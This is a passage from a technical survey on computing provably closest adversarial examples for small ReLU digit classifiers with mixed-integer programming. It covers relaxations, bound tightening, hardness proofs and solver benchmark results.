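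If the altered digit lies in another region, the search has to include that region's edges. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* by Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) writes out the problem for a single region. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality that keeps its pre-activation on the correct side of zero, and the target label must score higher than each of the other labels. A network with three layers of eight hidden units and ten labels therefore has 24 inequalities for the hidden units and nine for the labels. Fixing the activation pattern makes all of them linear in the pixels, so the problem becomes an ordinary linear program.

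Ranking the pixels no longer solves this program, because changing a pixel to favour the target label over the true digit may favour a third digit even more, or may push a hidden unit across zero and so take the image out of the region. But every linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a vertex, where only a limited number of pixels can be partly changed.

### Counting pixels at a vertex

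Suppose the direction in which each pixel may change is also fixed. Each pixel then lies between its original brightness and its limit, which is white, black or a cap such as 0.2. The total change is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The pictures that meet all the conditions form a flat-sided shape in 784 dimensions, and at least one optimal picture is at a vertex, or corner, of this shape.

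In a plane, a corner is a point where two lines meet. In 784 dimensions, it is a point where at least 784 independent constraints are binding, meaning they hold with equality. Suppose k of these 784 come from the network's signs and comparisons. The other 784 − k must come from the pixels, and each fixes one pixel at either its original brightness or its limit. So at most k pixels can change only part of the way to their limits.

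The two-pixel network matches this count. At its optimum, the only binding network constraint is the comparison between the two labels, and only the first pixel is partly changed. If each pixel can change by at most 0.18, the first pixel reaches that limit and the second rises part of the way to it, so there is still one partly changed pixel for one binding constraint.

A hidden unit can add another partly changed pixel. Suppose the gap is 0.6 and pixel R has an effect of 1 per unit of brightness until it reaches 0.6, where a hidden unit switches on and reduces the effect to 0.2. Pixel S has an effect of 0.5 throughout. If R starts at 0.2 and S at 0.1, the best attack raises R to 0.6, which closes 0.4 of the gap, and then raises S to 0.5, which closes the rest. Both pixels stop short of white. The two binding constraints are the one on the sign of the hidden unit's pre-activation, which is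 exactly zero, and the comparison between the labels.

For the network with 24 hidden units, some closest adversarial example therefore has at most 24 + 9 = 33 partly changed pixels out of 784. If the ten outputs also have ReLUs, as in Fischetti and Jo's model, the ten constraints on their signs raise the limit to 43. In practice, the limit stays at 33 as long as the target label's output is positive. The target's sign constraint is then not binding, and each other label has at most one binding constraint, because its sign constraint binds only if its pre-activation is zero, while its comparison with the target binds only if its output is positive.

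These limits are high compared with the two or three changed pixels that Fischetti and Jo report, and they rise with the size of the network. With 784 or more hidden units, the limit is at least the number of pixels in the image, so it tells us nothing. We also can't assume that only a few constraints will bind. Croce, Rauber and Hein mention that many of a region's constraints bind at the solution, which makes it hard for their attack to determine which region to search next.

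The argument also doesn't limit how many pixels go all the way to black or white. Suppose a linear classifier has a gap of 0.6 and every pixel has an effect of 0.01 and room of 1. The smallest L1 change then turns 60 pixels from black to white. Minimising L1 therefore gives a sparse change only if a few pixels have effects that are large compared with the gap.

The minimum distance limits how many pixels can reverse completely. A pixel that goes from black to white adds 1 to the L1 distance, so an altered digit at distance 3 can contain at most three such pixels. Grey pixels, such as those along the edge of a pen stroke, add less than 1 when they change to black or white, so more of them can change this way.

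### Why L-infinity changes spread out

The same count gives the opposite result for the L-infinity distance. The program now has one more unknown, the largest permitted change W, so at least 785 constraints must bind at a vertex. A pixel's own constraints can hold it at W above or below its original brightness, or at black or white, but not at its original brightness unless that was already black or white. Every pixel therefore either changes by the full W or ends up black or white, except for a number of pixels limited by the network's binding constraints. On an MNIST digit, black background pixels may stay unchanged because they cannot get any darker, but no such limit applies to grey pixels.

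In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues compare the two kinds of change on a picture of a 9, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They computed the nearest picture whose score for 4 is at least as high as its score for 9, once under L1 distance and once under L-infinity distance. Only the L1 change is sparse. This is one digit, chosen as an illustration, but it fits the argument above. They also note that an L1 distance of 5, spread evenly over an MNIST picture, would change each pixel by only about 0.006.

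### Fewest pixels and least total change

Minimising the number of changed pixels, the L0 distance, is a different problem, although minimising L1 often gives a similar answer. Suppose again that the gap is 0.6. A black pixel with an effect of 0.6 and room of 1 can close the gap alone, at a total change of 1. Two light grey pixels at brightness 0.7 each have an effect of 1 but room of only 0.3, so closing the gap takes both, at a total change of 0.6. Minimising L1 therefore changes the two grey pixels, even though changing only the black one would minimise L0.

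The answers differ because minimising L1 ranks pixels by their effect per unit of change, whereas minimising L0 ranks them by the most they can contribute, which is effect times room. If every pixel has the same room, the two rankings agree, and for a linear classifier with two labels the L1 optimum also changes the fewest possible pixels. This happens in the example with P and Q, where no single pixel can close a gap of 0.6.

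The L1 program is a relaxation of Zhu's program for L0, which uses binary variables uⱼ to mark the pixels that may change. If each uⱼ may instead take any value between 0 and 1, minimising their sum makes each uⱼ equal to the size of the change in its pixel, so the sum is the L1 distance.

If brightness stays between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so the minimum L1 distance is a lower bound on the number of pixels any attack must change. For example, if a solver proves a minimum of 2.3, every attack must change at least three pixels. For the network with two layers of 50 units, Tsay and colleagues report an average minimum of 6.51 over the digits that all three of their formulations solved within an hour. Even the sparsest successful attacks on those digits must therefore change at least 6.51 pixels on average.

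## Why the program is hard to solve and how tighter bounds help

If the LP relaxation's lower bound is far below the true minimum, the solver has to branch on many units before it can discard any branches. Narrower pre-activation ranges and stronger constraints on each unit both raise the bound. Neither is likely to make the search fast for every network, because the problem is provably hard in general.

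### Hardness results

Suppose we ask whether any image within a given distance of a digit fools the network. If we are given such an image, we can easily check it by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this kind of question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An algorithm that always answered it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

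The minimum L1 distance is hard even to approximate, although some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always come close to the optimum. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of this minimum, where n is the number of units and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the factor grows with network size and doesn't give its value for any particular network.

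The proof turns a known hard problem, set cover, into a search for an adversarial example. Set cover is the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element on a list. An example is hiring the fewest translators who together speak every language on a list. For this example, Weng and colleagues' network would have one pixel per translator, all black in the original image. A pixel counts as on only if its brightness exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of translators. For each language, the network takes the largest signal from the translators who speak it, and it outputs the smallest of these values. The output is positive, which counts as fooling the network, only if every language has at least one translator whose pixel is on.

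Hiring a translator therefore adds almost one unit of L1 distance. If there are 100 translators and the smallest sufficient team has seven, the minimum distance is 7 × 0.99 = 6.93. An algorithm that closely approximated the distance would also approximate the size of the team, and earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover to within a factor of about ln n unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues treat each maximum and minimum as a single operation. Building them from ReLUs takes extra neurons, so the limit on approximation still grows logarithmically, but the constant in front might be smaller.

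The theorem also limits attacks, because if a fast attack always found an adversarial example within a factor α of the minimum distance, dividing its distance by α would give an equally good lower bound. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, Weng and colleagues also show that, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm with this guarantee can run in time 2^f(n) if f(n) grows more slowly than nᶜ. This excludes many running times longer than polynomial.

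These proofs use specially constructed networks, but the difficulty does not seem to depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which training would hardly ever produce. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds a small random error to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Even then, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which most researchers doubt. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit.

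Soltanalian's networks encode logical formulas made of m clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its three statements is true. Every clause that holds adds 1/3 to the output, however many of its statements are true. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all clauses can hold at once from formulas in which at most 90% can, and the largest outputs for the two cases differ by at least m/30. The shift in output caused by the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than this gap, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The result concerns the largest output over all inputs between 0 and 1, not the distance from a given image. Soltanalian doesn't claim that the problem is hard for typical trained networks.

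All these theorems are about the worst networks of each size, as the size grows. We can't infer from them how hard the program is to solve for a trained digit classifier. The solver usually takes about a second on the network with 24 hidden units, but no theorem guarantees that larger trained networks stay manageable, so we can only find out by experiment.

### The relaxation of one unit

Suppose a ReLU unit has pre-activation a and output h. The big-M constraints are h ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻z, where s = h − a. In the LP relaxation, z can take any value from 0 to 1. Dividing the first constraint by M⁺ and the second by M⁻ and then adding them removes z:

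h/M⁺ + (h − a)/M⁻ ≤ 1, which is the same as h ≤ M⁺(a + M⁻)/(M⁺ + M⁻)

On a graph of h against a, this upper limit is a straight line from (−M⁻, 0) to (M⁺, M⁺). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it encloses a triangle. The real unit's output lies on the two lower sides, but the relaxation also allows any other point in the triangle. The error is largest at a = 0, where the real output is 0 and the relaxation allows values up to M⁺M⁻/(M⁺ + M⁻).

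Tjeng and colleagues point out that the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over this range. If we know only the range of the pre-activation, no linear constraints can be tighter, so we can shrink the triangle only by narrowing the range.

In the two-pixel example, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 on the distance, although the true minimum is 0.2. Label B scores h₁ + x₂, where h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − 2.4). The original picture has brightnesses 0.5 and 0.2, so B scores 0.2 and has to reach 0.6. Over all pictures, the pre-activation of h₁ ranges from −2.4 to 1.6, so the upper side of the triangle is h₁ ≤ 1.6x₁. At the original picture, the relaxation therefore allows h₁ to be as high as 0.8, although the real unit outputs 0. B can then score up to 1.0 without any pixel changing, so the lower bound is 0. It stays there until the solver branches on z, which gives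 a distance of 0.4 with the unit off and 0.2 with it on.

If we consider only pictures within a distance of 0.2 from the original, the first pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the pre-activation lies between −1.2 and 0.4. The upper side of the triangle becomes h₁ ≤ x₁ − 0.3, and B's score is at most x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. For that score to reach 0.6, the two brightnesses must add up to at least 0.9. They add up to 0.7 in the original, so the total change must be at least 0.2. This lower bound equals the true minimum, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

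The errors compound in a deeper network. If the ranges for a unit's inputs are too wide, the unit's own range will be too wide as well, which makes its triangle too large.

### Separate constants and stable units

Some of the 2017 encodings, such as Cheng and colleagues', use the same constant M on both sides of zero. M must be at least as large as both M⁺ and M⁻, and the upper side of the triangle becomes h ≤ (a + M)/2. With the narrow range from −1.2 to 0.4, M must be 1.2, which gives h₁ ≤ 2x₁ − 0.6. At the original picture this allows h₁ = 0.4, which is just enough for B to reach 0.6 without changing any pixels. The lower bound therefore falls from 0.2 back to 0, even though the range is as narrow as before.

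A single constant also keeps the solver from identifying stable units, which are always on or always off. If a pre-activation always lies between −3 and −1, the unit is always off and outputs 0. If it always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is always on and outputs its pre-activation. Neither unit needs a binary variable, and the relaxation of each is exact. With a single constant of 3, the solver has to treat both as if they could be on or off. Fischetti and Jo use separate constants, as do Tjeng and colleagues. Removing the separate constants slowed Tjeng and colleagues' solver more than removing any of its other improvements.

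Proving units stable can greatly reduce the number of binary variables. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST classifiers has 4,804 ReLU units. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, they could prove all but 121 of these units stable, on average. A second network with the same structure but trained differently had 546 units they could not prove stable, and it took far longer to verify. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a trained network is to verify. The same ranges can also rule out labels in an untargeted search. If the highest score one label can reach is below the lowest score another label can reach, no picture in the region can receive the first label.

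### Computing the ranges

To see how the methods for computing ranges compare, take one pixel x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

- p = ReLU(2x − 1)
- q = ReLU(2x − 0.8)

A unit in the next layer has pre-activation p − q. Since q is never smaller than p, this unit is always off. The true range of its pre-activation is −0.2 to 0, and the table shows the range that each method finds.

| Method | Work for each unit | Range found for p − q |
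|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | two sums | −1.2 to 1 |
| Parallel lines (Weng and colleagues) | products of weights | −0.7 to 0.48 |
| Linear programs | two linear programs | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Integer programs (Fischetti and Jo) | two MILPs | −0.2 to 0 |

Interval arithmetic treats each input separately. It calculates the upper end of the range using the highest possible value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest possible value of every input with a negative weight. Here p lies between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 1.2, so the upper end is 1 − 0 = 1. But p is 1 only when the pixel is white, and q is then 1.2. The upper end is too high because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the pixel that the two units share. The ranges are exact in the first layer if the pixels can vary independently, but they get looser in later layers.

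Linear programs account for the shared pixel. They minimise and maximise the pre-activation subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier units, so the error comes only from the triangles. At x = 0.4, for example, the relaxation allows p to be 0.4 while q is 0, so the upper bound is 0.4.

Weng and colleagues' method, Fast-Lin, avoids running a solver. It replaces the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines: the triangle's upper side and a line through the origin with the same slope. Each unit's output then lies between two weighted sums of its inputs, each plus a constant. Substituting these sums into the next layer and continuing back to the pixels requires only matrix multiplications. The strip contains the whole triangle and some points below it, so the resulting ranges are somewhat wider than those from linear programs.

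Only the integer programs prove that the unit in the example is always off. Fischetti and Jo go through the layers in order. For each unit, they remove all the other units in its layer and all later layers, then solve two MILPs. One maximises the unit's positive part x and the other its negative part s, and the two results serve as M⁺ and M⁻. Each program includes the narrow ranges found for earlier layers, which makes it easier to solve.

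Fischetti and Jo's smallest network needs 68 programs, two for each of its 34 ReLU units, and the 16 for the first layer are trivial. They give each program five minutes. If the solver runs out of time, they use its current upper bound on the maximum, which is larger than necessary but still valid. Units in the same layer don't depend on one another, so separate computers can work on them at the same time. The ranges hold for every picture with brightnesses between 0 and 1, so Fischetti and Jo can save them once and reuse them for every digit and target label.

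Tjeng and colleagues recompute the ranges for each digit, so they have to balance the time spent on ranges against the time this saves in the main search. Their progressive scheme starts with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a unit is stable, they stop, because a narrower range would not improve the program. Otherwise they solve a linear program for the upper end of the range. If the result is zero or less, the unit is always off and they stop. If not, they solve a second linear program for the lower end. They don't use integer programs to compute the ranges, but they suggest adding methods that take more time than interval arithmetic and less than linear programming, such as Weng and colleagues', between the two.

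### Finding a small region to search

Tjeng and colleagues can compute narrow ranges for each digit because in most of their tests they check whether changes below a fixed size can fool the network. A minimum-distance search has no such limit to start from, because the solver has to find the distance. At first, the altered digit could be any picture, and many units can be on for some pictures and off for others. Tsay and colleagues give this as the reason their minimum-distance problems are considerably harder than those with a fixed limit on the L1 distance.

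The best solution found so far, called the incumbent, limits which pictures we need to consider. If it changes the digit by a total of 3, any better solution must change it by less than 3, so we can compute the constants M⁺ and M⁻ for only the pictures within that distance. A solver already discards solutions worse than the incumbent, but this doesn't tighten the relaxation much if M⁺ and M⁻ still have to hold for all pictures.

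For the L1 distance, the computation has to use the limit on the total change. A total of 3 still allows any single pixel to go from black to white, so interval arithmetic, which treats each pixel separately, gains nothing from the incumbent. But the same limit means that a first-layer unit's pre-activation can change by at most 3 times its largest absolute weight, which is the dual norm from the previous section. Weng and colleagues build this into their formulas. If all 784 weights of a unit are 0.05 or −0.05, its pre-activation stays within 0.15 of its original value, whereas its range over all pictures is 39.2 wide. Linear programs can also include the limit as one more constraint.

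The incumbent must be fairly close to the optimum to help much. In the two-pixel example, the gradient attack found an altered picture at distance 0.4. Ranges computed for pictures within 0.4 of the original still give a lower bound of 0, as do ranges for any distance of 0.3 or more. An incumbent at 0.25 raises the bound to about 0.08, and one at 0.2 raises it to the true minimum, so it makes sense to run a good heuristic attack before computing the ranges. But these ranges are valid for only one digit, so a saved file like Fischetti and Jo's can't replace them.

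A binary search on the distance, described by both Weng and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues, also gives a small region without needing an incumbent. The solver checks whether any picture within some distance fools the network. If none does, that distance is a lower bound and the next check uses a larger one; otherwise, the next check uses a smaller one. In the two-pixel example, a first check at 0.1 keeps the first pixel at or below 0.6, so h₁ is always off. The second pixel can reach only 0.3, so no picture within 0.1 fools the network, and proving this takes no binary variables.

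Such a series is not necessarily slower than a single run that minimises the distance directly, because each check on a small region may be much easier than the full search. The solver can also combine the two approaches by minimising the distance within the region. If it finds an optimum there, that is the overall minimum, because any closer picture would also lie in the region. In the example, a second check at 0.2 therefore finishes the search.

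### Stronger constraints for a single unit

The triangle is the best relaxation if we know only the range of the pre-activation, but the program also contains the unit's individual inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use these inputs to derive stronger constraints. Their example is a unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so M⁻ is 1.5 and M⁺ is 0.5. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of up to 0.25. The output cannot exceed 0.5x₂. When x₂ is 0 the unit is off, and when x₂ is 1 its output is at most 0.5. Adding this inequality forces the output to be 0 whenever x₂ is 0.

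The error can be much larger with more inputs. In another of Anderson and colleagues' examples, a unit sums an even number of inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the sum is 0 and so is the output. The big-M relaxation allows an output of γ/2 times the number of inputs, which is 392 for 784 inputs between −1 and 1. The relaxation depends only on the sum, which would also be 0 if every input were 0, so it doesn't account for every input being at one of its limits.

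To write the stronger constraints in general, let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the smallest and largest values of wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is an input and wᵢ its weight. For any group I of the inputs, the output must satisfy

h ≤ sum over I of (wᵢxᵢ − zLᵢ) + (1 − z)(b + sum over the other inputs of Uᵢ)

If the unit is on (z = 0), this constraint limits the output to at most the pre-activation with some terms replaced by their largest values. If the unit is off (z = 1), the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the constraint still allows an output of zero. If I is empty, the constraint is h ≤ M⁺(1 − z), and if I contains every input, it is h ≤ a + M⁻z. These are the two big-M constraints, with constants from interval arithmetic. The other choices of I give the constraints that the triangle lacks.

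Together, these inequalities give the tightest possible relaxation of a single unit whose inputs can vary independently within their ranges. A unit with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, far too many to write down, but the solver can add them as needed. It first solves the relaxation and then, for each input, compares wᵢxᵢ − zLᵢ with (1 − z)Uᵢ. Taking the smaller value for each input gives, in one pass, the inequality that the current solution violates most, if it violates any. In the example with the inputs 1 and 0, the relaxation allows h = 0.25 with z = 0.5. The smaller values are 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second, and adding 0.5 × (−1.5) to their sum gives h ≤ −0.25, which excludes the false solution.

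An equally strong alternative gives every unit its own copy of its inputs, which adds one continuous variable to the program for every weight. By Anderson and colleagues' count, the network with 24 hidden units would then need 7,298 continuous variables instead of 818.

These constraints are the tightest for each unit alone, but the relaxation of the whole network can still be loose because they don't capture how units in the same layer depend on one another. They also cannot help in the two-pixel example, where h₁ has only one input and the triangle is already the tightest relaxation. Only a narrower range raises the bound there.

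Tsay and colleagues propose a compromise between the big-M constraints and the full set of inequalities. They divide a unit's inputs into a few groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. With one group, the relaxation is as strong as big-M, and with one group per input it is the tightest possible. Splitting a group makes the relaxation tighter. Two groups need only four of the inequalities above, and two of these are the big-M constraints.

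The choice of groups affects how tight the relaxation is. Suppose a unit adds four inputs, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 3. For inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, the real output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to 0.5. If the first two inputs form one group and the last two the other, the group sums are 2 and 0, the limits of their range, and the grouped relaxation allows only 0. If each group instead contains a 1 and a 0, both sums are 1, the middle of their range, and the grouped relaxation still allows 0.5.

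The best grouping therefore depends on the picture, which isn't known in advance. Tsay and colleagues instead sort the weights and cut the list into groups of equal size. For the weights 1, 1, 100 and 100, this puts the two small weights in one group and the two large ones in the other. In their tests, this worked better than random groups.

They can also use linear programs to find the range of each group's sum. Unlike Anderson and colleagues' inequalities, these ranges account for how the inputs within a group depend on one another. With two or more groups, this takes two linear programs per group and two more for the whole pre-activation. Adding groups also makes every linear program in the search tree larger, so a tighter relaxation does not always save time. In most of their tests, two or four groups outperformed big-M, but performance declined with about seven or more.

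## Solver experiments: which networks have been solved to proven optimality

In 2017, a commercial solver running on a notebook computer found the provably closest adversarial digit in every test on networks with up to 48 hidden units. With 70 hidden units, it succeeded in two tests out of three. In later experiments, a newer solver given up to an hour per digit solved most digits at 100 hidden units but only about one in eight at 200. Researchers have also run exact methods on networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units, but only to check whether a change below a fixed size can fool the network.

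### Closest adversarial digits on small networks

Fischetti and Jo trained five networks on MNIST, with test accuracies between 93% and 96%. On each network, they ran 100 searches for the smallest L1 distance, with no limit on the change in any single pixel. They used the solver CPLEX 12.7 on a four-core notebook and stopped each search after 300 seconds. They ran the searches once with the pre-activation ranges that CPLEX computes and once with the tighter ranges from their own integer programs.

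| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Solved, CPLEX's ranges | Solved, tightened ranges | Mean time, CPLEX's ranges | Mean time, tightened ranges | Mean gap, CPLEX's ranges | Mean gap, tightened ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0% | 0% |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s | 0.2% | 0% |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s | 11.6% | 0% |
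| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s | 38.1% | 0.7% |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s | 71.8% | 11.4% |

The mean times count each unfinished search as 300 seconds, so they understate the true mean solving time wherever some searches didn't finish. On the network with 46 hidden units, tightening reduced the average number of branching nodes from 228,632 to 20,309 and made the search 13 times faster.

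The gap shows how much an unfinished search has proved. CPLEX normally calculates it as the difference between the incumbent's value and the lower bound, divided by the incumbent's value. If Fischetti and Jo do the same, the unfinished searches on the largest network had an average gap of about 77% with CPLEX's ranges and 35% with tightened ones. For an incumbent at distance 4, a 77% gap means the search has proved that no adversarial example is closer than about 0.9, and a 35% gap raises that bound to 2.6.

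The number of hidden units doesn't fully determine how hard the searches are. With CPLEX's ranges, the solver finished 97% of the searches on the network with 48 hidden units but only 64% on the one with 46. The 46-unit network has 20 units in its first layer instead of eight. This may matter because first-layer units depend directly on the 784 pixels, so many of their on-off combinations are possible, up to 256 for eight units and about a million for 20. But Fischetti and Jo trained only one network of each shape, so the difference could also come from the particular weights.

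The times in the table exclude the time spent tightening the ranges. For the largest network, tightening requires solving 160 integer programs, each with a five-minute limit, which could take more than 13 hours in the worst case. Fischetti and Jo say that few of the programs reached the limit, but they don't give the total time. Computing M⁺ for a unit is the same problem as finding the picture that maximises its output, which they could do within a second on the smallest network. The 68 programs for this network should therefore take about a minute at most. Since the tighter ranges save only 0.4 seconds per digit there, tightening may take more time than it saves unless one wants to attack many digits.

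Fischetti and Jo also tried two larger MNIST networks, one with 104 hidden units in eight layers and one with 186 in six. They report only that such networks have computing times of an hour or more, and recommend heuristics for them.

Tjeng and colleagues computed minimum distances for 100 MNIST digits on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, and ran every search to completion. For the L-infinity distance, they report solve times 100 to 1,000 times shorter than Reluplex's. They took Reluplex's times from a paper by Weng and colleagues instead of running it on their own machine, but different hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

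Tsay and colleagues ran the hardest L1 searches on digits. Their networks have two hidden layers of 50, 75 or 100 units, and the target is the label with the second-highest score on the original digit. They used Gurobi 9.1 on a desktop processor with 12 threads, allowed an hour per search, and tightened the ranges with linear programs. The table compares the big-M program with their own programs, which divide each unit's inputs into two or four groups. The table's counts are probably out of 100, since their other tests used 100 images.

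| Hidden layers | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 52 solved, 675 s | 93 solved, 151 s | 89 solved, 167 s |
| 75, 75 | 16 solved, 547 s | 37 solved, 311 s | 31 solved, 424 s |
| 100, 100 | 7 solved, 711 s | 13 solved, 573 s | 10 solved, 778 s |

The average times cover only the digits that all three programs solved, at most seven for the largest network. The big-M time can fall from 675 to 547 seconds on a harder network because the average leaves out more of the difficult digits. The solved digits are probably also the ones with the closest adversarial examples, because the solver has a smaller range of distances to rule out. Their average minimum distance does fall as the networks grow, although the networks may also differ in how easily they are fooled.

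These results aren't directly comparable with Fischetti and Jo's. Tsay and colleagues used a faster computer and a newer solver, and allowed twelve times as long for each search. Their condition was also easier to meet. The target label only had to score at least as high as the true one, whereas Fischetti and Jo required it to beat all nine other labels by 20%. Even so, their big-M program solved only about half the digits on a network with 100 hidden units.

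### Which parts of the program save time

Tjeng and colleagues removed three improvements one at a time to measure the effect of each. They tested whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could fool an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units. The test fixes the L-infinity radius, so the solver doesn't look for a minimum distance. They used Gurobi 7.5.2 and allowed 1,200 seconds for the main search.

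| Improvement removed | Computing ranges | Main search | Total | Mean nodes | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| interval arithmetic before linear programs | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| ranges for the restricted region only | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| separate constants M⁺ and M⁻ | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

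In the third row, the ranges must hold for all possible images, as Fischetti and Jo's do. Tjeng and colleagues computed most of these ranges once, in 3,593 seconds, and left that time out of the table. The wider ranges made the main search about 700 times slower, but total time grew only 16-fold because the full method spends nearly all its time computing ranges for each image.

With a single constant, most of the extra time went into computing the ranges, probably because the stable units stay in the linear programs for later layers and make those programs larger and looser.

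From these results, Tjeng and colleagues expect their method to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's, which has separate constants but no restricted region. They didn't have Fischetti and Jo's code and never ran the two methods against each other. The estimate is also hard to apply to minimum L1 distances, because Fischetti and Jo's search has no fixed radius to restrict the region, and their integer programs give tighter ranges than the linear programs in the experiment. The test network is also unusual, because its training made most of its units stable within the radius.

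Solving time also depends on the solver. On the same task, Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds. GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images.

A more recent paper, *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), does minimise the L1 distance. One of its seven test problems is to find the smallest L1 change that makes a network prefer a given wrong label. *FormuEvo* uses a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to search for integer programs that a solver can finish quickly. The search starts with eight versions of a program. In each of five rounds, the model receives existing versions with solver statistics, such as the number of branching nodes, and writes eight new ones. The method discards versions that give a wrong optimum on small test problems and keeps the fastest.

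The final comparison used Gurobi 10.0 on 100 harder instances, with one processor thread and a limit of 600 seconds. The standard program solved 71 instances and averaged 69.5 seconds, while the program from the language-model search solved 86 and averaged 21.4 seconds. These averages are shifted geometric means, calculated by adding a second to each time, taking the geometric mean and subtracting the second again, which gives slow runs less weight than an ordinary average does. The standard program's ordinary average must be at least 174 seconds, because it left 29 instances unsolved at 600 seconds.

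The networks are smaller than full-size digit classifiers. Yuan and colleagues list their dimensions as 40, 160 and 20, which most likely means 40 inputs, one hidden layer of 160 units and 20 labels. They don't name the data. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the 86 solved instances don't show that a solver could handle an MNIST network with 160 hidden units in the same time.

The winning program differs from the standard one in two ways. First, it uses separate lower and upper limits for each pre-activation instead of a single constant. Fischetti and Jo's 2017 model already had separate limits. Yuan and colleagues date their standard program to 2019 and cite Tjeng and colleagues' paper for the problem, but that paper's program also has separate limits. The standard program is therefore weaker than both published programs, and part of the improvement over it comes from using limits they already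 had.

The second change concerns the pixels. Where Fischetti and Jo use a single variable dⱼ for each pixel's change, the winning program uses an increase dⱼ⁺ and a decrease dⱼ⁻:

xⱼ = x̃ⱼ + dⱼ⁺ − dⱼ⁻, with 0 ≤ dⱼ⁺ ≤ 1 − x̃ⱼ and 0 ≤ dⱼ⁻ ≤ x̃ⱼ

It then minimises the sum of all increases and decreases. If a pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the increase is 0.4 and the decrease is 0. An increase of 0.5 with a decrease of 0.1 would give the same brightness, but it would add 0.6 to the sum instead of 0.4, so it can't be optimal. For an MNIST digit, splitting each change this way replaces 1,568 inequalities with 784 equations and limits on single variables, which solvers handle more easily.

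Yuan and colleagues don't test the two changes separately on this problem. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that the separate limits matter most, but Yuan and colleagues' comparison with EvoCut makes this less certain. EvoCut, an earlier method that uses a language model to add constraints to an existing program, added the triangle constraints for each unit to the standard program. If those constraints use the separate limits, they make each unit's relaxation as tight as in the winning program. Yet EvoCut's version solved only 73 instances, so tightness may not explain most of the gain.

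Tsay and colleagues also found that equally tight programs can differ in speed. On their network with two layers of 100 units, they looked for the largest lead a wrong label can gain over the true one within an L1 distance of 5. With their two-group program, the solver solved 59 of 100 problems. It solved 41 when they wrote the same relaxation with extra inequalities instead of extra variables. With 20 groups, it solved 22 using the version with extra variables, while the other version needed about a million inequalities per unit and was too large for them to generate.

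### Networks with thousands of units at a fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues' largest network has 107,496 ReLU units and classifies small colour photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Each colour value could change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The solver took 15 seconds per image on average and timed out on only 0.31% of images. The table compares this network with four of their MNIST networks, for which each pixel could change by at most 0.1.

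| Network | ReLU units | Units not proven stable | Mean time | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 s | 0.31% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s | 0.01% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| MNIST, same design, different training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s | 3.0% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s | 16.5% |

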